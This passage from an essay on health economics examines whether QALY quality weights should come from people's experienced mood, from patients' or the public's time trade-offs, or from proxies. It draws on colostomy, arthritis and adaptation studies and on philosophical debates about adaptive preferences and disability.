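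Weights based on experience might favour different patients. Dolan expects them to give mental health services more priority, and people's valuations of their own health partly support this. Brazier and colleagues report that anxiety or depression lowered values more than any other dimension in the Swedish and Chinese surveys, but usual activities mattered most in an American study and pain in a German one.

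Putting the standard survey questions, such as time trade-offs, to patients instead of the public would not meet Kahneman's objection. He noted that a question about a colostomy draws patients' attention to something they "often mercifully forget".

No experiment can establish the opening premise, that a weight should express how life feels to the people living it. In 1997, Kahneman and colleagues limited their theory to cases where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", and they did not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters.

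### How to turn feelings into weights

Dolan (2008), in *Developing methods that really do value the 'Q' in the QALY*, proposes asking people in different states of health how they think and feel about their lives. One way to turn the answers into weights is to survey a large sample about their health and life satisfaction, then estimate how much lower satisfaction is among people with each health problem. Dolan (2011), in *Using Happiness*, develops the use of happiness data to value health.

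A satisfaction scale has no mark for being dead, which makes it difficult to convert ratings into weights. Suppose people in full health rate their lives at 7.5 out of 10 on average and people with severe depression rate theirs at 4.5. If a rating of 0 is equivalent to being dead, the weight for severe depression is 4.5 ÷ 7.5 = 0.60. If a rating of 2 is equivalent to being dead, the weight is (4.5 − 2) ÷ (7.5 − 2) = 0.45. The survey can't show which weight is right because the same answers produce both.

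Weights could also come from mood. Researchers can prompt people at random moments, or use the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report what they did and how they felt in each. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, consider that method as an alternative to stated preferences. Mood has a more natural zero. If time that feels neither good nor bad adds nothing to the total, someone who cares only about feelings can treat it as equivalent to being dead. Dividing the average mood of dialysis patients (0.70) by that of healthy people (0.83) in the study by Riis and colleagues would then give life on dialysis a weight of 0.84. But that division assumes that a mood of 1 is twice as good as a mood of 0.5, which nobody has shown.

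If a questionnaire leaves out what matters to people, changing the source of its weights would not fix it. The EQ-5D-5L accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in people's wellbeing, according to *Health and happiness research topics*, an essay on improving health measures. A longer questionnaire that also covers relationships, coping and self-worth accounts for 40% to 60%.

### What colostomy patients feel and what they would give up

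People with a colostomy, a bowel opening and bag, are a hard case for weights based on mood. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies*, surveyed 195 patients by post, including 100 whose colostomy had been reversed, and 567 members of the public online. Current patients, former patients and the public reported about the same mood, a result that Kahneman found "almost impossible to believe".

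Current patients nevertheless wanted to be rid of the colostomy. They imagined having 120 months to live and said how many they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) reports a median answer of 18 months, which gives a weight of (120 − 18) ÷ 120 = 0.85. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower, about as low as the public did. Kahneman put the loss implied by their answers at twice that of current patients, which would make the former patients' weight about 0.70.

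Smith, Sherriff and colleagues suggest that former patients were applying a theory about what a colostomy must have done to their lives, rather than remembering how they had felt. Current patients seem to misremember too, since they recalled being much happier before the operation than healthy people are.

The former patients may instead have remembered correctly. Their colostomies all turned out to be temporary, and people who hope for a reversal seem to adapt less well, as Smith and colleagues found in *Happily Hopeless*. The 2006 survey compared different people after the event, so it cannot show whether the former patients misremembered their experience or had a worse one.

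### How theories of wellbeing explain the 18 months

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, which interpret the colostomy results differently.

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On their view, if colostomy patients feel as good as everyone else, the weight should be close to 1, and a patient who trades 18 months of life for a reversal gives up good time for little gain. Hedonists can also explain her choice by saying that she believes she used to be much happier than she probably was.

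Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Colostomy patients want normal bowel function enough that they would give up 18 months of life for it, so on this view the loss is real even if it does not show in their mood. Many desire theorists, though, count only the desires people would have if they knew the facts, and patients might give up less time if they knew how little their mood would improve. The adaptation exercise that Damschroder and colleagues tested did not change how many years people would give up, which suggests that knowing this might not change patients' answers much. But the exercise only asked people to think back over events in their own lives, and real information about patients' moods might have a larger effect.

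On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whatever they feel or want, such as health, friendship, knowledge and the freedom to choose among worthwhile activities. The valuation of a colostomy then depends on what it takes away. *Living with a Stoma* cites research in which patients described changes in their roles, relationships and sense of identity, and other research in which patients had come to appreciate parts of life they had not considered before. Someone has to judge how much these changes should count, because neither the mood reports nor the 18 months can show that.

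### Objections to relying on feelings

Loewenstein and Ubel warn that a government that judged policy only by people's moods might see no loss in a rise in the number of people with paraplegia. They argue that people care about the range of things they can do, even if they can be happy with a narrower range. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum call these abilities "capabilities" and think policy should aim to expand them.

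A defender of experience can reply that such a government would still have reasons to prevent spinal injuries. The first weeks after an injury are often terrible, and national surveys show a lasting fall in life satisfaction after people become disabled. This reply answers the practical worry better than the philosophical one, because it makes the value of preventing paraplegia depend on how bad people feel. Anyone who thinks that losing the use of one's legs matters in itself will still object. The related worry that people lower their hopes to fit their circumstances applies to what patients want as well as what they feel.

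Another objection is that one person's "pleasant" may be another person's "neutral". Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, say that people interpret quality-of-life scales differently, which produces inconsistent results across groups and tasks. Patients might also overstate their well-being to researchers. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this by telephoning people with Parkinson's disease. They told half that the call came from their clinic and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life, so at least these patients were not exaggerating for their doctors.

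There is some evidence that people use scales of feeling in similar ways. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, in which patients rated their discomfort every minute. For 53 patients, an observer made the ratings instead. The observer's ratings predicted the patients' later judgments about as well as other patients' own ratings did (correlations of 0.71 and 0.67). But an observer can see a patient wince, while a person with a long-standing disability may show no such sign of how they feel day to day.

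Another way to avoid the problem is to compare each person's feelings only with her other feelings. Kahneman and his collaborators did this with the U-index, the share of time in which a person's strongest negative feeling is more intense than her strongest positive one. The index was about 18% for American women. It works even if one woman uses higher numbers than another, provided each rates her good and bad feelings on the same scale. But it counts an hour of mild irritation as much as an hour of agony.

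Brazier and colleagues note that economists also question what a mood report is worth, because people give up nothing when they make one. The example of the amnesic man is a fair answer, because his choices show no preference between the toasters even though one of them hurts him.

The objection that I think hedonists find hardest to answer is that people care about things other than how they feel.

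Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment in which respondents compared two patients who both die at 70 after a month in intensive care. One patient has less pain, more control or better support for the family. Respondents shortened that patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good. Three quarters gave up some healthy life in at least one comparison, and the median trade was more than seven months for an improvement that lasted one month.

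The respondents in the intensive care experiment had both lives in front of them and still gave up months, which suggests that they value a good death and are not just misjudging its length. A hedonist could attribute their choice to the peak-end rule and say they give too much weight to how a life ends, but the cold-water mistake mostly disappears when people can see what they are choosing between. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who compare a long and a short painful episode on paper almost always choose the one with less pain. If the respondents do value a good death, the value of a life is not simply the sum of its moments in any order. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also finds philosophical problems in the assumptions that each period counts separately and that timing does not matter.

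### Which of the patients' answers to use

The colostomy results show how much the valuation depends on which answer is used. The figures below are for ten years of life. Those for former patients are approximate because they are based on Kahneman's statement that the loss was twice as large.

| Answer used | Quality weight | QALYs from ten more years with a colostomy | QALYs from a reversal that lasts ten years |
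|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients' mood | Close to 1 | About 10 | About 0 |
| Current patients' time trade-off | 0.85 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Former patients' time trade-off | About 0.70 | About 7 | About 3 |

At £30,000 per QALY, a health service could justify spending almost nothing, £45,000 or about £90,000 on reversing a colostomy, depending on which valuation it uses. All three figures come from people who have lived with a colostomy. Preferring people who know both states doesn't settle which figure to use, because current patients also remember life without a colostomy.

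Kahneman once believed that feelings added up over time were the right measure, but by the time of his lecture he had concluded that this position was "not tenable". People's feelings during the day correlate with their life satisfaction at only about 0.4, and he thought both mattered. He recommended collecting several measures and letting policy makers choose between them, because survey respondents could not make that choice for them.

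Loewenstein and Ubel would still base valuations on choices but make sure the people choosing know what research has found about life with the condition. They suggest panels of citizens who hear from experts and then deliberate. This would let people give weight to independence or a good death without relying on false beliefs about mood.

Information may not be enough. In another of their examples, respondents chose between two operations for colon cancer, each of which cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% died, while with the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as a colostomy. More than 90% of respondents said they would rather have any of the complications than die, yet most chose the operation with more deaths. Attempts to talk people out of this choice had little success.

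Before using data labelled "patient values", the developer of a decision-support tool therefore needs to know whether the patients reported their mood, rated their satisfaction with life or said how many years of life they would give up to avoid the condition, and whether they still had the condition when they answered.

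## The arguments for using the public's valuation and for using that of people living with the condition

Most agencies would ask a developer to use the public's valuations even if the developer had good first-hand data. Helgesson and colleagues reviewed the reasons researchers give for either choice in 82 articles, and sorted them into 16 themes that favour using patients' valuations and 19 that favour using the public's. Going by their tables, about 50 of the articles mention that patients know the condition better, and about 30 mention that the public pays for care. Only four raise the worry that the public may be biased against disabled people.

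Many of the arguments on one side have a counterpart on the other. For example, supporters of patients' valuations say that healthy people are too far removed from serious illness to judge it, while supporters of public valuations say that patients are too far removed from full health. Helgesson and colleagues think first-hand valuations are more accurate overall because the people who give them are better informed, but they don't regard the matter as settled. They disclose that one of the four had helped to produce Sweden's first-hand value set.

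They asked only which source gives the most accurate valuation of a health state, and set aside arguments about who should control spending as irrelevant to that question. But the usual case for public valuations depends on those arguments, so a defender of first-hand valuations has to answer them too.

### Those who pay should decide

The payer argument runs as follows:

1. In a tax or insurance system, the general public pays for health care.
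2. People who pay for something are entitled to decide how to spend their money.
3. Quality weights help to decide how health services spend it.
4. So quality weights should come from the general public.

A representative sample of the public includes people with the condition, so the fact that they pay taxes too is no objection to using one. A more serious difficulty is that respondents to valuation surveys don't say how money should be spent. In a time trade-off, a man might say he would give up four years of life to escape paraplegia, but that is a preference about his own life, not a view that the health service should spend less on keeping people with paraplegia alive. Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues (2005), in *Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?*, object to the term "social values" for this reason, since the result is only an average of personal, "off the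 cuff" judgments. Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues (2025), in *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, write that economic evaluation in health arguably needs people's views on what society should do, yet most surveys collect their preferences for themselves.

It is also unclear whether the people who pay for health services want to do the valuing. Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, held six focus groups in Sheffield with 30 members of the public. Most were surprised to learn that health services rely on valuations from people who imagine a condition, and many were critical. One compared it to asking passers-by, instead of the owner, what a Porsche is like to drive. Some still wanted the public to have a say, and one suggested giving the public half the weight and splitting the rest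 between patients and carers.

Thirty people from one area cannot represent the country, and the researchers had just shown them data in which the public misjudged patients' experiences. Even so, the finding is a problem for the payer argument, because if payers are entitled to decide, they may also choose to have someone better informed do the rating.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will be ill

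Another defence of public valuations uses the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it. The Washington Panel appealed to it in 1996, and other writers make the same point by comparing public health care to insurance:

1. Fair rules for sharing out health care are those people would choose before knowing which illnesses they would get.
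2. Members of the public, most of whom are healthy, are roughly in that position.
3. So the rules should use their valuations.

The claim that healthy people are behind a veil of ignorance is doubtful, because they know their age, family history and current health. Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues, quoted by Helgesson and colleagues, argue that treating the public as a stand-in for patients assumes every citizen is equally likely to need every kind of care. The comparison with buying insurance also doesn't fit someone born with cerebral palsy, who never had a chance to buy cover before having the condition.

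A veil also makes people impartial but not well informed. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of ten years with paraplegia and a 1% chance of ten years with severe depression, and an insurance scheme can afford to cover a cure for only one of them. A healthy woman with no bias towards either group of patients believes that paraplegia takes 0.4 off the value of each year and depression 0.2. She expects to gain 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 QALYs from covering paraplegia and 0.02 from covering depression, so she chooses paraplegia. If the losses for people living with these conditions are in fact 0.1 and 0.4, she gains only 0.01 QALYs from her choice, when covering depression would have gained her 0.04.

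Anyone choosing behind a veil would therefore want to know what each condition is like. The Washington Panel accepted this, since it wanted valuations from a representative sample of "fully informed members of the community". In one of the articles that Helgesson and colleagues reviewed, Gandjour went further and used the economist John Harsanyi's version of the veil to argue for patients' preferences, reasoning that satisfying them does most for social welfare.

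The insurance comparison supports one criticism of first-hand valuations. Someone buying insurance against a spinal injury has reason to care about the terrible first months and the risk of an early death, as well as the settled years that follow. A valuation from a woman who has used a wheelchair for ten years covers only the settled years. Researchers could fill that gap by asking people at different stages after an injury. Their answers would serve an insurance buyer better than the buyer's own guesses about those stages.

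### Whether patients have an interest in the result

About two dozen of the reviewed articles mention vested interest. The argument is that patients stand to gain from decisions about their treatment, so they may skew their answers, and that the public's answers are more trustworthy because the public has less to gain.

A patient who shaded her answer would rate life with her condition lower to strengthen the case for a cure, or higher to strengthen the case for treatment that keeps her alive. But many patients want both, and survey respondents seldom know which decision their answers will be used for.

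Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients often give higher values than the public, which works against them when they need treatment that improves their health. This is a good reply for cures but not for life extension, where a self-interested patient would give a high rating. Other evidence fits better with patients answering honestly. Neither the Parkinson's patients whom Loewenstein and Ubel telephoned nor the dialysis patients seem to have exaggerated how well they felt, though nobody had asked them for valuations they knew would affect funding.

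Patients also have less reason to distort their answers in a large survey. In a national survey of thousands, one patient's answer hardly changes the weight. In a survey of 60 people recruited through a patient organisation that is campaigning for a drug, the respondents may know what is at stake and agree on which answer would help. An agency can deal with this by running the survey itself. The public also has an interest in the result, because taxpayers gain when the health service spends less.

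### What people living with a condition know

The most common argument for first-hand valuations is short:

1. A quality weight should express how good or bad life in a health state is.
2. People who live in the state know this better than people who imagine it.
3. So the weight should come from people who live in it.

Some parts of life with an illness are especially hard to picture, and few outsiders know how treatment for cystic fibrosis affects a patient's week. *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis* describes interviews in which people with this lung disease valued different amounts of treatment, including intravenous antibiotics, inhaled medicines and physiotherapy.

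People without a condition can also miss differences between severe states. Helgesson and colleagues quote the example of a stroke that paralyses one side of the body. A healthy person may think that losing speech as well would make little difference, because both states look dreadful, but to someone living with the paralysis the difference is enormous. Public valuations could therefore undervalue a treatment that restores speech but not movement. Patients' ratings, however, bunch together near the top of the scale, so they may fail to show that one treatment for a mild problem is better than another.

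Critics of first-hand valuations reply that a patient usually knows only one condition, while a health service has to compare many. Brazier and colleagues report the objection that patients judge themselves against others with similar problems, so a value of 0.8 from people with arthritis may not mean the same as 0.8 from people with depression. When members of the public rate both conditions, they at least apply the same standard to each.

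Helgesson and colleagues raise a deeper objection. A health state may include what a person is able to do as well as how the state feels, and if it does, a healthy observer might notice lost opportunities that the patient no longer notices. The patient could not be wrong about the state if it consisted only of how it feels. Whether getting used to a condition makes people overlook such losses is a separate dispute. The objection also assumes that healthy observers know which opportunities a condition takes away, an assumption researchers can check.

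### Testing the public's beliefs

In *Are preferences over health states informed?*, Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017) asked 62 members of the public how six EQ-5D profiles would affect five parts of life: activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships and avoiding being a burden. They then estimated the same effects from a survey of 8,022 people in six countries, 79% of whom had a diagnosed disease, and compared how the two sources ranked the profiles.

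Six profiles make 15 pairs, so there were 75 comparisons across the five parts of life. The public got eight of them wrong. In many pairs, though, one profile was at least as bad as the other on every dimension, and almost anyone would rank those correctly. The eight errors are 23% of the 35 comparisons that required some knowledge.

In five of the errors, the public expected moderate trouble with walking to do more harm than moderate trouble with usual activities. It expected this for every part of life, and the survey showed the reverse. In two others, the public underestimated the harm of severe anxiety or depression. It expected a profile with extreme pain and severe physical limitations to be worse for relationships and enjoyment than one with severe anxiety or depression and only moderate pain, but the survey again showed the reverse. In the remaining error, the public overestimated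 how much anxiety and pain reduce independence compared with problems of mobility and self-care.

The public also ranked the six profiles in the same order for all five parts of life, while the patients' ranking changed from one part to another. Members of the public may have answered every question from one overall impression of how bad each profile was. If so, some of the consistency that people admire in public valuations comes from not knowing the details. The errors on activities and independence also weaken the idea that healthy people judge lost opportunities well.

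This was a pilot study. Two thirds of the public sample had a degree, the two groups answered differently worded questions, and comparing rankings did not allow a test of statistical significance. Public respondents were also right in 77% of the harder comparisons, so the results show specific, correctable mistakes more than general ignorance.

### When a majority rates a minority's lives

Lundberg, in *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, objects to public valuation on grounds of fairness as well as accuracy. The argument can be put like this:

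1. Researchers would reject a study that asked a majority group to report a minority's experiences.
2. Public valuation asks mostly nondisabled people to say what disability does to a life.
3. So researchers should reject public valuation too.

Including some disabled people in the sample does not answer the objection, because their ratings barely change the average. If 12 of 1,200 respondents use a wheelchair and rate that life at 0.9, while the other 1,188 rate it at 0.6, the average is 0.603.

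Lundberg also replies to the payer argument, saying that health systems aim to reduce inequities and direct resources to the people with the most need, and that the majority cannot reliably judge by imagination whether a treatment has helped a minority.

Defenders of public valuation can point out that anyone may become disabled. Someone who rates life after a stroke may one day live that life, whereas members of a majority who judge a minority will usually never belong to it. This argument is reasonable for conditions that people commonly develop with age, but weak for conditions present from birth. Defenders can also say that respondents rate short descriptions of health, not groups of people. But prejudice about disability could easily affect how someone reacts to "unable to walk about", and the resulting weight applies to everyone who fits the description.

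The gap between the two groups can be modest when both rate the same descriptions. *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D* produced two value sets for a questionnaire for people with impaired mobility, one from the UK public and one from people with impaired mobility themselves. The public's values were 0.039 lower on average, a difference the researchers thought patients would probably find meaningful. Over ten years, it amounts to 0.39 QALYs, or £11,700 at £30,000 per QALY.

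First-hand valuations would not remove every distortion that worries Lundberg. A low rating may reflect buildings without lifts and employers who discriminate, which are problems medicine can't fix. Disabled people face these barriers and may have absorbed some of the public's prejudices, so their ratings can reflect both.

### Authority over the budget and knowledge of the state

Karimi and colleagues use a formula that helps to separate what payers are entitled to decide from what they may simply have wrong. It gives the value of a health state as

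U = f(c₁(h,t), …, cⱼ(h,t))

where h is the health state and t the time spent in it. Each c is one consequence for the person's life, such as how much independence she has, and f combines the consequences according to how much each one matters. What the consequences are is a matter of fact, although they differ from person to person. How much they matter is a value judgment.

Suppose there are only two consequences, loss of independence and loss of enjoyment, each measured from 0 to 1, and the public thinks they matter equally:

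weight = 1 − 0.5 × (loss of independence) − 0.5 × (loss of enjoyment)

Suppose a condition's weight is 1 minus the average of two losses, the first of which is in independence. If the public believes that paraplegia causes losses of 0.5 and 0.3, it arrives at a weight of 0.6. If people living with paraplegia report losses of 0.15 and 0.05, the same formula gives 0.9. The two groups have the same values and disagree only about the facts. Now suppose that the payers give independence 0.8 of the importance. Applying their priorities to the losses reported by people with paraplegia gives a weight of 0.87.

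The payer argument only partly holds once facts are separated from priorities. It supports letting the public decide how much to spend on health, whether to favour the worst off and, arguably, how much independence matters compared with enjoyment, but not using the public's guesses about how much independence people with paraplegia have. A time trade-off combines facts and priorities in one number, so an agency that uses it to respect the public's priorities also adopts the public's factual mistakes.

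Some economists would resist the separation. If a quality weight is only a preference, no fact about a health state can make the weight right or wrong. Helgesson and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction is easier to draw for people who do not equate value with preference. But preferences also depend on beliefs. A woman who would give up four years of life because she thinks she could never work again might give up fewer if she learned that she could.

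Defenders of the public's authority could instead start from a distinction made by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. As *Preferences as fairness judgments* explains, he distinguishes the private value of health, which concerns the things that matter to a particular person, from its public value, which concerns the range of worthwhile activities open to members of the population. He holds that a liberal state should care about the public value. That would justify a collective judgment about which activities are worthwhile, but not today's surveys, which ask people what they would want for themselves.

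### Informing the public first

If the public should set the priorities and people with a condition know the facts, an obvious compromise is for members of the public to hear first-hand accounts of the condition before they rate it. Brazier and colleagues favour this approach. They reject giving decision makers two results, one from each kind of valuation, because each result would need its own cost-effectiveness threshold and inconsistent decisions would be hard to defend in court.

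The best test so far is the experiment in which McTaggart Cowan and colleagues played recordings of people with rheumatoid arthritis. These are the average time trade-off values from the group that rated the disease before and after listening, beside values that patients had given in an earlier study:

| Rheumatoid arthritis | Public, before the recordings | Public, after the recordings | Patients |
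|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

For severe arthritis, the recordings closed about two fifths of the gap between the public's value and the patients'. For mild arthritis there was no gap beforehand, and the recordings raised the public's value above the patients'. The recordings seem to have made people rate arthritis of every severity as less bad, whether or not they had rated it too low before. The comparison is rough because the patients in the earlier study may not have matched the descriptions exactly, but it suggests that information can raise the public's value above the patients' as well as bring it closer.

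Discussion without such recordings had much less effect in Sheffield. Karimi and colleagues describe a larger experiment there, which included the 62 people whose beliefs they tested, in *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values* (2019). In meetings of about two hours, small groups valued six profiles by time trade-off, discussed what life in each would be like, and valued them again. Among the 57 people who completed both rounds properly, about 75% of the values changed on average, but the rises and falls cancelled out, so no profile's average moved by more than 0.058.

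The transcripts help to explain why. Of 33 disagreements, participants agreed to differ in 19, passed over nine and resolved only five. They mostly exchanged opinions. In one of the few exchanges where someone learned a fact, a participant admitted that "out of ignorance I tend to think pain is controlled", and another told her it was not.

Earlier studies of deliberation had mixed results. Karimi and colleagues count four in which some values changed after reflection and deliberation, and one in which they did not. Brazier and colleagues describe a panel of 15 people who valued 41 health states repeatedly over six months. Group discussion did not significantly change their values, though they found it reassuring. ISPOR's *Let's Think for a Minute* (2013) reports that 74% of participants in a person trade-off study changed their answers after deliberating. The Sheffield figure was almost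 the same, but the averages there did not change, so the 74% figure alone is little evidence of whether deliberation changes a quality weight.

Information can change valuations, so whoever chooses it has a good deal of power over the result. Dolan and colleagues gave respondents descriptions of poor health and added a line on how satisfied people in that state were. When satisfaction was high, respondents became more likely to prefer a longer life in poor health to a shorter one in full health. Low satisfaction made them less likely to, except when the description already included extreme pain.

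Focus group participants saw this danger. They wanted the public to hear facts and examples of daily life, and they distrusted emotional appeals. Powell and colleagues also found it contradictory that participants thought patients' answers were more accurate than the public's, yet many were unwilling to change their own answers after seeing the patients'.

Researchers have usually judged information a success if it brought the public's values closer to patients'. That test makes sense only if the patients are right, in which case an agency could use their values directly and skip the recordings. Comparing expected with actual consequences, as Karimi and colleagues did, is a better check because it tests what people believe about a condition and lets them decide how much it matters.

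First-hand accounts are also difficult to use in practice because an EQ-5D profile does not name a disease. The same profile can describe someone with arthritis, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. These people might describe needing help to wash very differently, and somebody would have to choose which accounts to play. Brazier and colleagues suggest describing how a health state affects independence, relationships and dignity without naming the disease. For now, first-hand accounts are easier to use for valuing a single condition than for building a national value set.

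### People who cannot answer

Infants and many people with severe cognitive impairment or advanced dementia cannot rate their own lives, so someone else has to do it. A proxy may describe the person's health by filling in a questionnaire, or may value it by saying how many years of life would be worth giving up. It matters which of these the proxy does, because they are very different tasks. A mother can often say whether her son is in pain, but to value his health she must decide how much of his life she would trade to end his impairment.

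The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Valuing child and adolescent health* (Powell, Rowen and colleagues, 2021) reports earlier research which found that adults' stated preferences depend on whom they imagine in the health state. An adult could picture herself as she is now, herself as a child, or a child she knows, none of whom is the child whose treatment is in question. An adult who imagines severe cognitive impairment is also likely to imagine losing her own abilities, which someone born with the impairment never had.

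The studies that Peeters and Stiggelbout pooled and the colonoscopy study suggest that proxies can judge a patient's state fairly well. But researchers could check the proxies' judgments only because these patients could report their own states. They can't make the same check for patients who can't speak for themselves and so have to rely on proxies.

Proxies are probably more accurate about what they can see. The focus group participants thought mental health problems were harder for outsiders to understand than physical ones because they are more hidden. A nurse has the same difficulty when trying to tell whether a man who does not speak is anxious. Several people who know him well can compare what they have noticed about how he sleeps, eats and responds to company. If they agree, a careless judgement is less likely, though they could all be making the same mistake. Exhaustion or hope may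 also affect a parent's answers.

The better-informed argument can still guide the choice of proxy here. It supports choosing family members and carers with long daily contact over a doctor who sees the person twice a year, and any of these over a member of the public who has only a five-line description. The argument is strongest when the proxy is describing the person's health. When carers put a value on that health, their answers include a judgment about what makes a life good, and daily contact cannot show that the person would share it.

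## Whether adaptation makes a favourable valuation less trustworthy

A woman who has used a wheelchair for ten years might rate her life at 0.9 because she has learned to work, travel and see friends with it, or because she has stopped hoping to do any of those things. People who favour first-hand valuations trust her rating because she has lived with the condition, while critics worry that living with it has lowered her standards.

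### Eight ways to adapt

In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) asked whether adaptation makes patients' ratings a morally doubtful basis for allocating care. They divided adaptation into eight forms because someone who admires one form may distrust another.

| Form of adaptation | Example | Does it support using the first-hand valuation? |
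|---|---|---|
| Skill enhancement | A woman gets better at handling her wheelchair | Yes |
| Activity adjustment | A cyclist with paraplegia takes up wheelchair racing | Yes |
| Changed goals | A man who cared most about winning races comes to care more about coaching | Yes |
| Altered conception of health | A woman comes to see health as being able to live as she chooses | Harder to place |
| Heightened stoicism | A man lets his happiness depend only on what he can achieve | Harder to place |
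| Lowered expectations | A woman resigns herself to doing less | Doubtful |
| Suppressed recognition of full health | A man no longer realises what full health would let him do | Doubtful |
| Denial | A woman will not admit how little she can do | Doubtful |

Brazier reports that Menzel and colleagues count three forms of adaptation in favour of patients' valuations and find three others suspect. Two more forms, an altered conception of health and stoicism, fall between these groups. Helgesson and colleagues found the first among the arguments for patients' valuations and the second among the arguments on both sides.

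New skills, activities and goals support a favourable valuation because they improve the life itself. The cyclist can exercise and compete again, which someone imagining paraplegia may not have allowed for. Denial and a fading sense of what full health is like are mistakes, and Menzel and colleagues did not want social policy to rest on "judgments that are factually mistaken". Lowered expectations need not involve any false belief, but the resignation in them bothers people.

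It is hard to tell changed goals from lowered expectations. A man who gives up mountaineering after an injury and takes up chess may love chess as much, or may have settled for what he could still do, and he may not know which. Suppose his rating of life with the injury rises from 0.6 soon afterwards to 0.9 ten years later, with 0.2 of the rise due to new skills and activities and 0.1 to lowered expectations. An agency that refused to count lowered expectations would use a weight of 0.8. But a time trade-off or a mood report gives only the overall rating, so the agency would have to guess how much of the rise came from each.

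Menzel and colleagues concluded that quality-of-life ratings should not rely on the patients' perspective alone or on the public's alone. Even if the public ultimately decides, it must first understand how patients rate their own lives. According to Brazier, they also distinguished a patient's own utility, which the patient can report best, from society's valuation, which might exclude gains that come from denial.

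Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, points out that leaving out those gains ignores a real difference in suffering. If two people have the same illness and one copes through denial, she suffers less, and on any plausible theory of wellbeing that makes her better off in at least one respect, though denial may still be bad for her overall. Jølstad adds that an agency that ignores adaptation will underrate conditions people rarely adapt to, such as depression and chronic pain, compared with those they do. Jølstad proposes treating adaptability as a feature of the illness and estimating it for patients as a group, which would also stop individuals from losing priority because they cope unusually well.

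That last danger is a fairness problem even when every patient rates their life honestly. Dolan, whom Helgesson and colleagues quote, thought it might be unjust if patients lost out because their efforts to adapt had made treatment look less valuable. Mosquera (2023), in *QALYs, Disability Discrimination, and the Role of Adaptation*, describes a version called "double adaptation". Suppose two patients rate their lives at 0.9, one of them after adapting to a disability, and both then develop the same unrelated illness. The nondisabled patient's rating drops to 0.5, but the disabled patient's drops only to 0.7 because she has had practice in adapting. Treatment would return both to 0.9, so the nondisabled patient would gain 0.4 and the disabled patient 0.2. A service that ranked patients by gain would treat the nondisabled patient first. Mosquera presents this as a possibility, and nobody has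 shown how often it happens.

### Contentment under deprivation

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that people form because better options are out of reach, and that is therefore a poor guide to what is good for them or what they are owed. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) traces the idea to the political theorist Jon Elster, who modelled it on the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour and that he never wanted them. For Elster the fault lies in how the preference formed, because the fox changed his mind without noticing why. A fox who deliberately cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit would not have an adaptive preference.

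Nussbaum thinks the fault lies in what the person prefers. Most people give up childhood dreams of becoming a great singer or basketball player without noticing, and are no worse off for it. On her account, a preference is adaptive when someone has come to prefer going without something people need to live well, such as health, bodily safety or self-respect.

Sen used the idea to criticise governments that judge how people are doing by how satisfied they are. In 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5% of widowers but 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, although the widows had more malnutrition and related illness. A government that relied on those answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

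Critics of first-hand valuations extend this reasoning to disability:

1. People who are deprived of something important often come to feel satisfied without it.
2. Their satisfaction then reflects what they have learned to expect, so it is poor evidence that their lives are going well.
3. Disability deprives people of something important.
4. Disabled people's favourable ratings come from this kind of adjustment, and not from new skills, activities and goals.
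5. So their ratings are poor evidence that their lives are going well.

Sen's example supports the first two steps because the widows' health could be checked without asking them how they felt. There is no comparable check on whether life with paraplegia is good overall. A critic has to supply a theory of what makes a life good, and the other side may reject it.

Many patients also differ from the fox, who says he no longer wants the grapes. The contented colostomy patients' mood had adapted, but they still wanted normal bowel function. Brazier makes the general point that people who adapt to a condition might still choose full health if they could. Jølstad cites the philosopher Polly Mitchell, who argues that adaptation to illness mostly isn't adaptive preference.

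### Disability as a difference

The claim that disability deprives people of something important is close to the "Standard View", the philosopher Ron Amundson's term for the view that having a disability is typically bad for a person. *Disability and Well-Being* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026) notes that until recently people more often assumed this view than defended it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that critics who call disabled people's satisfaction adaptive, in Nussbaum's sense, have already assumed that disability is bad, when the ratings were supposed to help determine whether it is.

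Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* that a physical disability makes a person different without by itself making her worse off, which she later named the "mere-difference" view. She distinguishes local quality of life, meaning how well things go in one area, from overall quality of life. Being gay can make life harder in some areas, for example through stigma, yet many gay people value being gay and few would say that it makes their lives worse overall. Barnes thinks physical disability works the same way. She quotes the writer Rebecca Atkinson, who was slowly going blind but was inclined to refuse a cure, and who wrote that "what you lose in one place you gain elsewhere". Barnes accepts that disability devastates some people, but she claims that no one can tell how well a life is going just from the presence of a disability.

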